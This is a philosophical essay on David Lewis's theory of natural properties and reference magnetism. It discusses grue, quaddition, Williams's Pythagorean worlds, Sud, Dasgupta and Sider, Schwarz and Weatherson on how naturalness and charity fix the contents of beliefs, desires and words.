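
Lewis thought that beliefs and desires need the same kind of constraint as words. When two interpretations of Karl fit his evidence and behaviour equally well, we have to choose between them using principles of humanity, which include a preference for eligible contents.

Suppose Karl has seen a thousand green emeralds before *t*. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so they can't change the relative probability of the two. If his credences started at 0.1 and 0.001, the ratio is still 100 to 1 afterwards, and if they started the other way round, it is still 1 to 100. Under Lewis's principles of humanity, we attribute to Karl "a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue", so we prefer the interpretation on which he started with more credence in "all emeralds are green". A learner could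 similarly use definition lengths to set its own starting probabilities.

Weatherson explains the preference in terms of what it is reasonable to believe. Someone needs more evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are grue than to reasonably believe that they are all green. Karl has seen enough to support the belief about green but not the one about grue, so a charitable interpreter credits him with the former. What he means by "green" then depends on what he believes and what he uses the word to communicate. On this reading, naturalness affects the meanings of words only through its effect on thought, and scoring words by the naturalness of their referents is just a useful shortcut.

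Much the same is true of desires. Lewis compared a basic desire for long life with a desire for long life *unless one was born on a Monday*, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks. If Karl knows that he was born on a Thursday, both desires give him the same reasons to look both ways before crossing the road. They would give him different reasons if he discovered that he had really been born on a Monday. With the gerrymandered desire, he would then be as content to die after 2,000 weeks as after 4,000, and would prefer either to 4,001. But Karl may never get such evidence, and even if we know how he would react to it, we may be able to make the gerrymandered desire fit by attributing other strange attitudes to him. The presumption in favour of eligible contents counts against doing so.

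It is less clear how to apply this presumption to a complete set of credences. It can't require Karl to be confident only of things with short definitions, because if he is 99% confident that an emerald is green, he must be at least 99% confident that it is green or grue, and at least as confident of any longer list of alternatives that includes green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difficulty for Lewis's formulation, which refers to the properties a person believes or desires himself to have without specifying how to extract them from credences and utilities.

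A belief can be reasonable even when it involves gruesome properties. Weatherson's example is "all emeroses are gred". An emerose is either an emerald observed before *t* or a rose not observed before *t*, and a thing is gred if it is either green and observed before *t* or red and not observed before *t*. Anyone who thinks that emeralds are green and roses are red should agree that all emeroses are gred. The presumption makes better sense if it applies to the credences and basic values Karl starts with, which determine how he responds to evidence. Lewis described it as a presumption about a person's inductive biases and basic values, but he did not say how to count the connectives in a bias.

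Lewis used the same idea to answer a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. *Quaddition* is an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever any of the numbers is above a certain limit. The puzzle is what makes it true that Karl, who has never worked with numbers above the limit, intends to add and not to quadd. We can interpret anything he has said to himself as an instruction to quadd, and his dispositions may not help, because he might just give up when the numbers are very large. Lewis answered that adding is the more natural thing to do, since quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Kripke's puzzle had seemed to require some positive fact about Karl that favours addition, but on Lewis's view addition can "win by default", so if nothing about Karl favours either interpretation, he intends to add. People can still intend to quadd, but they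 have to do or think something that makes addition fit badly.

### Part of what having content is

Lewis denied that this was a theory about human psychology, according to which people happen to think in fairly natural terms and interpreters should expect them to. He also denied that he was advising us to assume, without evidence, that other people think in natural terms. And he rejected the idea that certain properties count as natural *because* people think about them.

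Lewis believed that all three views mistakenly suppose we could first work out what people think while treating all properties as equally eligible, and then check which properties their thoughts are about. He argued that if all properties were equally eligible, too many interpretations would fit, and there would be no definite thoughts to check. But if common sense can exclude the perverse interpretations without any general appeal to naturalness, as Wolfgang Schwarz suspects, we may be able to find out what people think first and ask how natural it is afterwards.

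Lewis compared contents with laws of nature. For him, a generalization is a law because it belongs to the theory that best combines simplicity and strength, so it is no coincidence that the laws form a fairly simple system. Similarly, a state has its content because the best interpretation assigns it that content, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. It follows that we could never discover people who share our evidence, behaviour and brain workings but mostly believe that things are grue. An interpretation that gave them those beliefs would fit no better than the ordinary one and would be less eligible, so it would be wrong. In Lewis's view, people think mostly about fairly natural properties because naturalness is part of what it takes for a thought to be about a property at all, not because humans are especially interested in such properties.

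## Whether naturalness is enough to fix reference, and who says what is natural

Putnam's permuted interpretations are usually less eligible than the ordinary one because they take longer to define, but Williams pointed out in 2007 that they need not be. For example, if we swap the two square roots of −1 throughout the complex numbers, every algebraic truth stays true, and neither root seems more eligible than the other. That sort of indeterminacy is easy to accept. Interpretations that we can describe without mentioning the ordinary one are a worse problem, and Williams found one on which all our words are about numbers.

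### An interpretation made of numbers

The interpretation comes from a method that the logician Leon Henkin devised for building a model of any consistent theory. Here is the method applied to a tiny theory, which contains only the sentences "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog":

1. Introduce a name for an example of each, so that the theory also contains "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
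2. Keep adding sentences, without contradiction, until the theory answers every question we can ask in its vocabulary.
3. Let each name refer to a different object, except that names share an object if the theory identifies their bearers. Any objects will do, so let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1.
4. Let "dog" apply to an object if the theory contains a sentence calling it a dog. Here "dog" applies to 0 and nothing else.

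Both of the original sentences are now true. The definition of "dog" is "x = 0", which has no connectives, whereas a definition of real dogs in terms of fundamental physics would be enormous.

People believe far more than two sentences, so the numerical interpretation of a real language would also be very long. Williams argues that it could still win:

1. Assume global descriptivism, and let the speakers' total theory consist of everything they find too obvious to question.
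2. Suppose that this theory is consistent and doesn't require there to be infinitely many things. Then, for some n, it is true in a model whose only objects are the numbers below n.
3. We can specify that model by brute force, listing the numbers each predicate applies to. Let m be the number of connectives this takes.
4. The numerical and ordinary interpretations both make the total theory true, so they fit equally well, and the more eligible one wins. If the ordinary one needs more than m connectives, it loses.
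5. The number m depends on the theory and not on what matter consists of. But suppose that quarks consisted of smaller particles, and those of smaller ones still. If only the properties at the bottom are perfectly natural, each new layer makes the definition of a dog longer.
6. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation needs more than m connectives.

Suppose that m is ten million, that the ordinary interpretation takes four million connectives when quarks are at the bottom, and that each extra layer below them adds another million. With seven or more extra layers, the ordinary interpretation takes more than m connectives, so the interpretation in terms of numbers is simpler. People in a world like this live among dogs and talk exactly as we do, but their words refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean.

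Williams finds it incredible that hidden structure inside quarks could make this difference. Our own world might also be Pythagorean, since nobody knows whether m is larger than the number of connectives needed to define our everyday vocabulary in physical terms. Even if we do refer to dogs, we would have no good reason to think so. Williams therefore thinks Lewis's solution may be worse than the original problem, because Putnam's permutations only left it unsettled what "dog" refers to, whereas in a Pythagorean world "dog" does not refer to dogs at all.

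Step 2 may seem unjustified, because anyone who accepts arithmetic believes in infinitely many numbers. Williams concedes that the argument may not work on the language of the person giving it. But we can apply it to other people who have no opinion about whether there are infinitely many things, and it would be just as absurd for *their* word "dog" to refer to numbers.

Another reply comes from Drobňák (2021), who argues in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* that we can compare two interpretations for naturalness only if we define both in terms of the same fundamental properties and relations. According to Drobňák, the numerical interpretation fails this test because it is independent of them. Williams had assumed only that arithmetical vocabulary has some finite definition in perfectly natural terms, the same in every world. Drobňák is right that this is a substantial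 assumption. But Henkin's method works with any collection of the right size, so someone could try rebuilding the model out of the smallest particles, which have fundamental properties.

### Why Daniels walks to the fridge

Weatherson answers Williams by looking at what people do when they hear a sentence. O'Leary says, "The beer is in the fridge," and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. This makes sense if the sentence was about where the beer was, but Daniels had no reason to get up if it was about a mathematical model.

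A truth of arithmetic holds in every possible world, so on Lewis's account of content, learning one rules out no worlds and changes none of Daniels's expected utilities.

Michael Morreau objected that Daniels's walk might be a remark in some complicated sign language, and a sensible reply to what O'Leary said about numbers. Weatherson responds with an example of an action that takes more effort. He once heard Mayor Bloomberg say that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated because of a hurricane, and he left with his family, including an infant. Nobody would go to that much trouble to make a mathematical remark, especially to a mayor who couldn't see it.

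Weatherson argues that scoring a word's possible meanings by use plus naturalness is only a shortcut, which works once we know roughly what language people speak but fails in extreme cases like Pythagorean worlds. I think this reply successfully defends Lewis, who preferred to start with beliefs and desires and adopted global descriptivism only to argue with Putnam on Putnam's terms. Williams directed his argument at global descriptivism and left open whether Lewis's own theory faces a similar problem. Pythagorean worlds remain a problem for anyone who hopes to work out what words mean just from the sentences people accept.

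But Daniels's walk is evidence only about when the whole sentence is true. It doesn't show that "beer" refers to beer, because we can permute the referents of the words without changing the truth conditions of any sentence.

### What "something" means

Two recent results rely on this gap between sentences and words. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud proves that even if every sentence already has definite truth conditions and predicates can be more or less natural, the word "something" still has more than one possible meaning.

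Sud treats the meaning of a predicate as a function from possible objects to propositions. "Is a cat" takes each object to the proposition that it is a cat. "Something" works one level up, taking the meaning of a predicate to a proposition. Normally it returns the proposition that at least one thing satisfies the predicate. The proof goes like this:

1. Assume that there is a proposition p that our language can't express, even with variables that may stand for any possible object. A language with no vocabulary for knowledge presumably can't express the proposition that someone knows that grass is green, and some richer language presumably stands to ours as ours stands to that one.
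2. Consider the function that takes every object to p. No predicate of ours has this function as its meaning. If "is F" did, then "x is F" would express p.
3. Invent a twisted meaning for "something". It works normally on every other function, but takes this one to the proposition that monkeys fly.
4. Now build up the sentences of the language from their simplest parts. The twist could first make a difference only where "something" combines with a predicate that expresses the exceptional function, and there is no such predicate. So every sentence keeps its truth conditions.

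Names and predicates mean what they did before, so the naturalness of predicates can't favour the normal meaning over the twisted one, and fit can't either.

We might not care about the twisted "something", because it supports all the same inferences as the ordinary one, and perhaps there is nothing more to the meaning of a logical word than the inferences it supports. Sud finds it ad hoc to take this attitude to logical words but not to predicates, and he has a second result that also involves a predicate. In it, he reinterprets a predicate that couldn't apply to anything, such as "is not identical to itself", to stand for a perfectly natural property that no actual thing has or could have had. For people in a world without quarks, one of the "flavours" that physicists ascribe to quarks might be such a property, provided that only quarks can have flavours and nothing else could have been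 a quark.

Every sentence that applies the predicate to a named thing is still false, because names refer to actual things. Sud then adjusts "something", "not" and "or" so that they work on the new meaning as if it were the old one. All the sentences again keep their truth conditions. The predicate's new meaning is perfectly natural, so if anything it is more eligible than the original.

Neither result affects what anybody believes or asserts, so both are much less alarming than Pythagorean worlds. In the first, the two meanings of "something" disagree only about a case that nobody can put into words. I would call this a blur in the meanings of words rather than a threat to meaning as a whole. But Putnam's permutations also preserve the truth conditions of sentences. Anyone who appeals to natural properties to rule out those permutations has the same reason to rule out Sud's interpretations,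 and natural properties alone won't rule out Sud's.

Sud's remedy is to let logical words be more or less natural too, a view that the American philosopher Ted Sider had already defended. Sider's argument resembled Kripke's puzzle about quadding. "Everything" might be interpreted normally in all the sentences we have used so far and bizarrely in new ones, unless "joint-carving interpretations of quantifiers are better interpretations." Sud noted that we could resist this argument by appealing to how ideally rational speakers would use the new sentences. That reply doesn't work against his own results, because his interpretations agree about every sentence, new or old.

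Sider's remedy goes well beyond Lewis. Lewis explained natural properties as the ones that make things resemble each other, and it is hard to see how "something" or "or" could pick out a resemblance between things. He also left it to physicists to discover which properties are perfectly natural. But we can define "everything" using "something" and "not", or "something" using "everything" and "not", and no experiment seems likely to show which is more fundamental. Sider's view therefore requires new metaphysics, except from philosophers who already believe that logical words stand for properties, such as properties of propositions.

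### Base languages and ways of counting

Lewis's measure of naturalness needs a rule for counting as well as a base language, and different rules can rank the same properties differently:

| Property | Connectives | Connectives and quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Having five particular perfectly natural properties | 4 | 4 |
| Being adjacent to something adjacent to something adjacent to something charged | 3 | 6 |

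The second property is more natural if we count only connectives, but the first is more natural if we also count each "something". The choice of what to count matters for reference only when two candidates are close, so it adds a little to the vagueness that Lewis already accepted in weighing eligibility against fit.

The choice of base language matters far more. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures the length of definitions in Lewis's base language. Cate uses a language based on a permutation that replaces objects with other objects, so each of her predicates applies to the replacements for the things that have some natural property. Permuted interpretations with long definitions in Sandy's language can have short ones in Cate's, so Cate can reach the conclusions that Lewis introduced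 eligibility to avoid. Williams suggests that the choice between the two languages may be a convention, although one convention might be objectively best.

It is also strange, as he notes, that the meanings of ancient Roman words should depend on definitions in terms of properties no Roman had heard of. A blunt answer is that we should judge a theory of reference by its results. If Sandy's theory gives more plausible results than its rivals about what people refer to, we have discovered that natural properties attract reference, and there may be nothing further to explain. But the argument about Pythagorean worlds gives us reason to doubt those results. Williams himself has no idea what a microphysical definition of a shoe or a piece of string would look like.

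### Three ways to repair the measure

One of three repairs Williams considers is to find perfectly natural properties above the level of physics. Geologists and biologists also discover laws, causes and real similarities, so perhaps some of the properties they study are perfectly natural in their own right. Adding layers beneath the quarks would then no longer lengthen the definitions of everyday things, and step 5 of the argument for Pythagorean worlds would fail.

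Giving biology its own perfectly natural properties abandons Lewis's sparse picture of the world, and Williams finds it embarrassing to need so much metaphysics to solve a local problem about meaning. It may also abandon the aim of explaining minds in other terms, since psychology might then have perfectly natural properties too, and belief or even reference could be one of them. Lewisians also often expect fundamental properties to vary independently of each other, which would mean that two physically identical animals could differ biologically. The property of being a shoe would still need a definition, since no science studies shoes.

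A second repair would be to stop measuring definitions and take it as a basic fact that green is more natural than grue and that biological kinds are more natural than kinds of artefact. We then wouldn't need to define anything in terms of physics, or even suppose that there is a fundamental level.

With only comparisons between properties, we can no longer add up naturalness to compare whole interpretations, each of which assigns referents to thousands of words. The comparisons can even go round in a circle, as they did for "rock", "tree" and "human". Voting theorists know this problem well, and Williams reports an argument by Hansen and Morreau that a version of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of combining rankings, causes trouble here. We could treat amounts of naturalness as basic and add those, but that leaves a lot of structure unexplained. Lewis also used *perfectly* natural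 properties to define what makes two things duplicates, and a later attempt to do without them ran into new difficulties.

The remaining repair still measures eligibility by length of definition, but uses a base language that reflects the interpreter's own interests. Williams calls this parochial eligibility and tests an extreme version in which the base language is English. "Shoe" then has a very short definition, as do words for most of the things English speakers care about, regardless of what physics discovers about the makeup of quarks.

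The English version has plenty of problems:

- English contains the word "refers", so we would be explaining reference partly in terms of itself.
- If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call "green", our word would pull theirs towards the wrong colour.
- We can point at a gruesome class and call it "that", which makes it as eligible as anything else.
- Creatures in an utterly alien environment could presumably refer to the things around them, but we would have no words for those things.
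- The theory could no longer predict that Newton meant rest mass. It would tell us only that his word "mass" is drawn towards mass, whatever that is.

An improved version of English might avoid several of these, and Williams thinks that some theory of this kind is credible. But any version would be arbitrary, because there is no evident reason to choose English over Mandarin. He thinks this is fatal if facts about reference explain things, because a list of what some group of people happens to have words for explains very little. But perhaps only the truth conditions of whole sentences explain anything, and the referents of words matter only because they help to determine those truth conditions. In that case we could hold a robust theory of what sentences mean and accept a parochial choice among the ways of dividing them into words. This fits well with Weatherson's answer to Williams, which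 concerned sentences, and I think it is the least objectionable of the three repairs.

### Shmatural properties

Crazy Cate might ask Sandy what is so special about Sandy's properties. Shamik Dasgupta developed a general challenge of this kind in 2018. Sider sets out the challenge and tries to answer it in *Dasgupta's Detonation* (2022).

A property is *shmatural* if it stands to the natural properties as grue stands to green. Lewis can say that words tend to refer to natural properties because of what reference is. But there is another relation, *shmeference*, that favours shmatural properties in just the same way, so our word "green", which refers to green, shmefers to grue. The same is true of belief. On Lewis's account, it is no accident that people believe emeralds are green rather than grue, but it is equally no accident that they *shmelieve* emeralds are grue.

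People who believe in natural properties usually think that we describe the world better in natural terms, that we should use those terms when we generalize from experience, and that scientists ought to look for laws stated in them. Dasgupta asks why natural properties would matter in these ways. He is happy with an answer based on human habits, like Goodman's suggestion that we should project green because "green" is the word we have long used in predictions. Lewis's followers can't accept that, since they think the value of natural properties is as objective as the properties themselves. If they say that looking for laws is part of what "ought" means, Dasgupta can point to another relation, *shmought*, and say that scientists shmought to look for shmlaws.

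One reply, which Sider bases on remarks by Jonathan Schaffer, is that this changes the subject, because we wanted to know what scientists ought to do and nobody cares what they shmought to do. Sider thinks the reply is right in the end but comes too early. He compares it to P. F. Strawson's claim that relying on past experience is reasonable by definition. Some people might expect the opposite of what they have observed, and call that "reasonable". If all we can say is that they use the word differently, our own standards begin to look arbitrary.

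Sider therefore asks when a choice of words makes a question less than objective. Some bars serve a green-apple drink in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. Given how English speakers use the word, the drink may be a martini. It would still have been one if we had all used the word more strictly, just as cats would still have had four legs if "cat" had meant *ostrich*. But whether it is a martini hardly seems an objective question, because the stricter meaning would have served us equally well.

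Suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and let *lithium-minus* be all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but that doesn't make the sentence any less objective, because lithium-minus is such an unnatural meaning. Sider concludes that a sentence fails to be objective when its truth value would change under some other meaning that does the same job and is *just as natural* as the actual one. "Shmought" doesn't meet this condition. Sider assumes that a full account of what scientists ought to do would mention natural properties, and replacing those with shmatural ones would make the account far less natural.

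Dasgupta could answer that the value of looking for laws still isn't *shmobjective*. Sider replies that only one of these two families of concepts is natural. He admits that this uses naturalness to defend naturalness. He compares it to arguing with a sceptic about the external world, where it is much easier to remain unconvinced by the sceptic than to convince them. That seems to me a fair defence for someone who already believes in natural properties, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe in them.

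Dasgupta and Sider can agree that "green" refers to green, which Williams's argument puts in doubt. They disagree about whether people who cared about shmeference instead of reference would be missing anything. If those people would be missing nothing, the privilege of natural properties comes from us, much as it does on the parochial repair. Lewis's answer to Putnam would then be weaker than he hoped. An ideal theory could still be false, but it might also be *shmtrue*, and only our interests would make its falsehood matter more.

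## What naturalness decides and what charity decides about desires

Even if some properties are objectively more natural than others, this leaves open a great deal about what people want. Lewis's example was a saucer of mud, which he borrowed from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In Schwarz's version, Mary orders a mushroom soup. We assume that she wants soup and thinks she will get it by ordering it. But her order makes just as much sense if she wants a saucer of mud and thinks that ordering soup is the way to get one:

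| | She wants soup | She wants mud |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that ordering brings soup | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence that ordering brings mud | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of soup | 10 | 0 |
| Utility of mud | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility of ordering | 9 | 9 |

If going without has a utility of 2, she should order on either interpretation.

Naturalness can't determine whether someone wants soup or mud, because mud is about as natural as soup. Mud may even be more natural, since a full definition of soup would presumably have to mention cooking and eating. If we always preferred the more natural content, we would also have trouble interpreting people who want a cappuccino, which is less natural than carbon dioxide.

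Lewis therefore needed a separate presumption about what people want, and he thought common-sense psychology contained one. Tastes differ, but we could not make sense of someone with a basic desire for a saucer of mud, that is, someone who wanted it for its own sake. The presumption doesn't count against a gardener who wants mud for her seedlings, because we understand what the mud is for.

### Mud that nobody will ever see

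The mud interpretation also has trouble explaining why Mary happily eats the soup when it arrives. If she had wanted mud, she would have sent the soup back. We could suppose that she mistakes the soup for mud, but the principles of fit count against this, because people normally form true beliefs about what is in front of them. So in the simplest version of the example, we may not need a presumption about desires.

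We do need one if the mud is out of reach. Suppose Mary wants there to be mud in galaxies so distant that their light will never get here. Her credence that there is some is 0.5, she gives its existence a utility of 6, and she is sure that nothing she does could change its probability. This desire adds 3 to the expected utility of every option she has. Ordering soup has an expected utility of 12 instead of 9, and going without has 5 instead of 2. New evidence might change how much the desire adds, but it would still add the same amount to every option. Mary will therefore behave like someone who doesn't care about distant mud.

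Plenty of people hope that there is life in distant galaxies, so refusing to attribute any desires about those galaxies wouldn't help. The only thing wrong with the desire for mud there is that it would be a very odd thing to care about, not that it is gerrymandered.

More generally, naturalness counts against gerrymandered contents but does nothing about contents that are plain and wrong:

| Content | Is it very unnatural? | Would it be strange? |
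|---|---|---|
| Wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved | Yes | Yes |
| Wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake | No | Yes |
| Believing, without evidence, in a bizarre history of mankind | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Wanting a cappuccino | Somewhat | No |

The example about history is Schwarz's. He also remarks that a desire for kangaroo soup is even more unusual than a desire for mud, so a presumption strong enough to exclude the desire for mud might also exclude the desire for kangaroo soup. Naturalness would then have little role.

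### Did Lewis believe in reference magnetism?

Schwarz thinks Lewis gave naturalness only a small role, and that reference magnetism was never his considered view. In the theory of language Lewis developed from the 1960s on, meaning depends on a convention of truthfulness and trust, which concerns whole sentences. People try to say "it's raining" only when it's raining, but they have no convention of meaning London by "London". A grammar may assign "London" the city, a set of sets, or anything else that helps to produce the right truth conditions.

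We could add that the correct grammar is the one with the most natural referents. Schwarz sees little point in this and asks why we shouldn't choose the second most natural referents instead. He also points out that Lewis had basically completed his theories of language and mind before he came to believe in natural properties, and that he didn't mention naturalness when he summarized his philosophy of language in 1986.

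Schwarz mainly objects that reference magnetism would allow words to have secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Membership in the administration is far more natural, so the word might come to mean only that, without anyone knowing. But if people use a sentence to communicate one thing, and all expect each other to do so, it can't secretly mean something else. *Reference Magnetism*, a blog post, makes a similar objection with colours. If red were so magnetic that every colour word referred to it, it would be hard to see how anyone could use "that book is blue" to tell people that a book is blue.

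Defenders of magnetism often cite the fact that people once called whales "fish". On the usual story, they were wrong because the word had always referred to a natural kind that excludes whales. Schwarz doubts this story but thinks he can explain it without magnetism. Speakers may have understood all along that a fish has to resemble other fish in its biology as well as its looks, in which case naturalness is part of what they meant by "fish". Nobody means anything like that by "bachelor", and we will never discover that some unmarried man isn't a bachelor because he lacks a hidden feature that typical bachelors share.

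### Sentences that nobody uses

Schwarz finds one place where naturalness affects Lewis's theory of language more directly. Nearly all English sentences are too long for anyone to use, and *Meaning Without Use* (Lewis 1992) asks how they get their meanings. If nobody utters a certain million-word sentence, nobody utters it falsely. So we are trivially truthful in English as far as that sentence is concerned, but we are just as truthful in any language that agrees with English about the sentences we use and gives the rest completely different meanings.

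Lewis had first tried to solve this problem, which Stephen Schiffer had raised, by measuring our trust in a sentence with the ratio

P(someone utters it, given that it is true) / P(someone utters it, given that it is false).

If people are fifty times as likely to say "it's raining" when it is raining as when it isn't, the ratio is 50. Lewis had hoped the ratio would also be above 1 for very long sentences, though both probabilities are tiny. By 1992 he had changed his mind. If we heard someone utter a million-word sentence full of clauses within clauses, we would think they were filibustering or trying to set a record. Its truth would make almost no difference to how likely they were to utter it, so the ratio would be about 1.

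Lewis's new solution was extrapolation. Our use of shorter sentences determines their meanings, those meanings determine the rules of the grammar, and the rules determine the meanings of all the other sentences. Many sets of rules agree about the sentences we use, but some of them are "bent". An example is an ordinary grammar of English with an added rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. He held that extrapolating means following the straight rules, and that we can easily tell these from the bent ones.

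Lewis didn't think we could define a straight rule as one that is easy to state in our own language, because that would use the meanings of our words to explain how they get their meanings. Schwarz thinks Lewis dismissed this option too quickly. We could say that long sentences mean whatever they mean according to the grammar that is simplest to state in English, since the statement of that grammar won't contain any of the long sentences. Schwarz also doubts that it would matter much if sentences nobody can understand had no definite meaning.

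Schwarz doesn't count extrapolation as magnetism, because it favours natural rules rather than natural referents for words. A reader commenting on *Reference Magnetism* disagrees, arguing that a grammar's rules include the meanings it assigns to words, so choosing the best rules looks much like balancing eligibility against fit.

Extrapolation can also affect sentences that people do use. Lewis imagines a community of devout theists with a sentence that might mean either that Max likes cookies or that God knows that Max likes cookies. They would use it the same way on either meaning. But straight rules build its meaning from its words for Max, liking and cookies, and it contains no word for God or for knowing, so it means that Max likes cookies. Naturalness therefore has a role in everyday language, though only in choosing between meanings that the speakers treat as practically equivalent.

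### The evidence of the letters

Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride reject Schwarz's reading and believe Lewis meant what he wrote in reply to Putnam. Their main evidence comes from Lewis's letters. In 1988 he described his view to the philosopher Peter Forrest as "inegalitarian-descriptivist", and hoped that once naturalness had excluded the most gruesome interpretations, fit could decide among those that remained. In 2001, the year he died, he wrote that fairly determinate thought or language "requires reference magnetism".

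They also see no conflict with Lewis's earlier work. He had explained how whole sentences get their truth conditions, and had admitted that this doesn't settle what the words in them refer to. On their reading, naturalness and the truth of the speakers' total theory settle the reference of words.

In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz accepts that someone could coherently use naturalness to fill the gap, but denies that Lewis was doing this when he answered Putnam. Putnam had argued that an ideal theory can't be false. If naturalness only selects between grammars that give every sentence the same truth conditions, it can't make any sentence false, so appealing to it can't answer Putnam's argument. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Janssen-Lauret and MacBride's account of how the two theories fit together.

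The letters are harder to assess. Schwarz thinks Lewis meant only that naturalness solves Putnam's problem on Putnam's own terms. He notes that Lewis goes on, in the letter to Forrest, to doubt how much farther one can get while ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. But Lewis called the position "my view", which would be odd if he were accepting Putnam's terms only for the sake of argument.

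Schwarz mentions a footnote he considers the best evidence against his view. It comes in Lewis's discussion of the countless lumps of matter, each differing from the next by a few particles, that could all equally well be called a certain cat. Lewis writes that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought", and that the more eligible ones win by default. Schwarz admits he had wrongly described this footnote as being only about thought.

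The evidence suggests that Lewis thought naturalness helps determine what words refer to, but it doesn't show that he thought it does so directly. He could have held, as Schwarz suspects he did, that "blue" refers to blue partly because blue is a natural thing to have beliefs about.

### Naturalness as part of being reasonable

Weatherson develops this possibility into a reading between the other two. On his view, naturalness affects meaning only by affecting which beliefs are reasonable, so Lewis changed only one part of the theory in 1983, his account of rationality.

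Weatherson argues that this requires two kinds of naturalness, which Lewis had treated as one. M-natural properties make things resemble one another and appear in the laws of nature. E-natural properties are the ones we can reasonably generalize about from a sample, without first learning that they support such generalizations. Colours are E-natural, since we easily conclude that unseen emeralds are green, but they aren't especially M-natural. Being an electron is highly M-natural, but someone who didn't know this couldn't reasonably infer the mass of one electron from the mass of another.

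He has a further argument based on Lewis's view that people believe things by ascribing properties to themselves. On this view, someone who believes that all emeralds are green ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, so sharing it doesn't make things alike. The same is true of the corresponding property for grue. So if we need more evidence to believe that all emeralds are grue than to believe that they are all green, M-naturalness can't be the reason.

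Weatherson thinks everybody has to accept E-naturalness in some form. Otherwise, the emeralds we have seen would give us equal reason to expect the next one to be green, blue, red or purple, because for each colour we can invent a word like "grue" that applies to all the emeralds so far. But E-naturalness needn't be the same in every possible world, and it might even depend on which properties humans in fact generalize about.

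If interpretation depends on M-naturalness, what we think and mean could depend on how many layers of structure there are beneath the quarks. Using E-naturalness instead removes this dependence on physics. It also rules out secret meanings like the one for "poiu", because a word can only have a meaning that its users' beliefs and intentions give it.

E-naturalness explains less about desires than about beliefs, because it concerns how much evidence we need before we believe something, and nobody needs evidence to want something for its own sake. Lewis used naturalness to exclude a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday. This desire seems unreasonable because the day someone was born has nothing to do with how good it is for them to go on living. That is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and so is the judgment against wanting mud. If Weatherson is right that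 naturalness matters only through reasonableness, then both desires are unreasonable in the same way, and measuring definitions is not enough to exclude them. Teaching a machine what people want by making it prefer natural hypotheses would therefore require supplying these judgments as well.

### Charity without mentioning ourselves

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we interpret people as having attitudes that *we* would consider reasonable. Schwarz objects that a theory meant to explain what it is to have beliefs and desires shouldn't mention the contents of our own. If Mary wants soup partly because people like us want soup, we still have to explain what makes it true that we want it.

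Requiring only that people want roughly the same things as one another doesn't help, because an interpretation on which everyone, including us, has a basic desire for mud would meet that requirement perfectly.

Schwarz suggests replacing the general principle with its particular instances. One is that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Another might be that they don't expect soup to turn into a kangaroo when unobserved. We still use our own judgment to write the list, but the instances don't mention our judgment, so the circularity disappears. Lewis could have understood his principle in the same way, using "reasonable by our lights" only to indicate which standards he had in mind.

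A list would have to be endless, though, because people don't have basic desires for saucers of gravel or wet cement either. We also recognize new cases without having learned them one by one, which suggests that a more general principle lies behind them. Schwarz thinks this principle needn't be Lewis's preference for objectively natural contents. That preference would make physics the final authority on what people believe and want, and he doubts that common sense gives physics that role.

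The list also applies only to human beings, so we would need a different one for some other animal if it enjoyed mud for its own sake. And a list doesn't explain what is wrong with its entries.

### Williams's alternative

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, offers a general principle instead of a list. He explains representation in three layers, starting with perception and intention, which he explains partly in terms of functions, then beliefs and desires, and finally language. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives a first approximation of the account of beliefs and desires, on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalizes their dispositions to act, given their perceptual evidence.

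Williams goes further than Lewis's 1974 constraint of rationalization by adding a new basic ingredient, facts about which beliefs evidence justifies and which actions are justified given someone's beliefs and desires. On his view, the correct interpretation is whichever one makes the person most rational. After seeing a thousand green emeralds, Mary would be justified in believing that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. So on the correct interpretation she believes that they are all green, and no separate rule in favour of natural contents is needed.

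Whether this excludes the mud depends on what we count as rational. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, places Williams in a tradition with Frank Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis, and notes that the most familiar theories of this kind appeal to means-end rationality, or choosing suitable means to one's ends. Mary's order is rational in this sense if she wants mud and thinks the order will bring it. Williams's facts about evidence will count against her belief that it will, but not against a wish for mud in distant galaxies, which requires no unjustified beliefs and leads to no unjustified actions. Reasonableness has to cover what people want for its own sake if it is to exclude that wish.

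If it does, the theory has several advantages. It treats grue emeralds, kangaroo soup and distant mud as three failures to be reasonable. It can also handle cappuccinos, which are reasonable to want however long their definition in terms of physics, and it avoids having to choose a base language. But it seems to make people too rational. Lewis thought there might be no fact about whether a compulsive thief wants the things he steals, whereas an interpreter looking for the most rational interpretation of the thief will be tempted to invent a good reason for every theft.

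The theory also relies on facts about what is reasonable, and these can't depend on what people believe and value, or Schwarz's worry about circularity returns. We may still ask why it is reasonable to expect green emeralds and not grue ones. If the answer is that green is more natural, then the theory still relies on naturalness to explain what is reasonable. If there is no answer, Williams has replaced an unexplained preference for natural properties with an unexplained standard of reasonableness.

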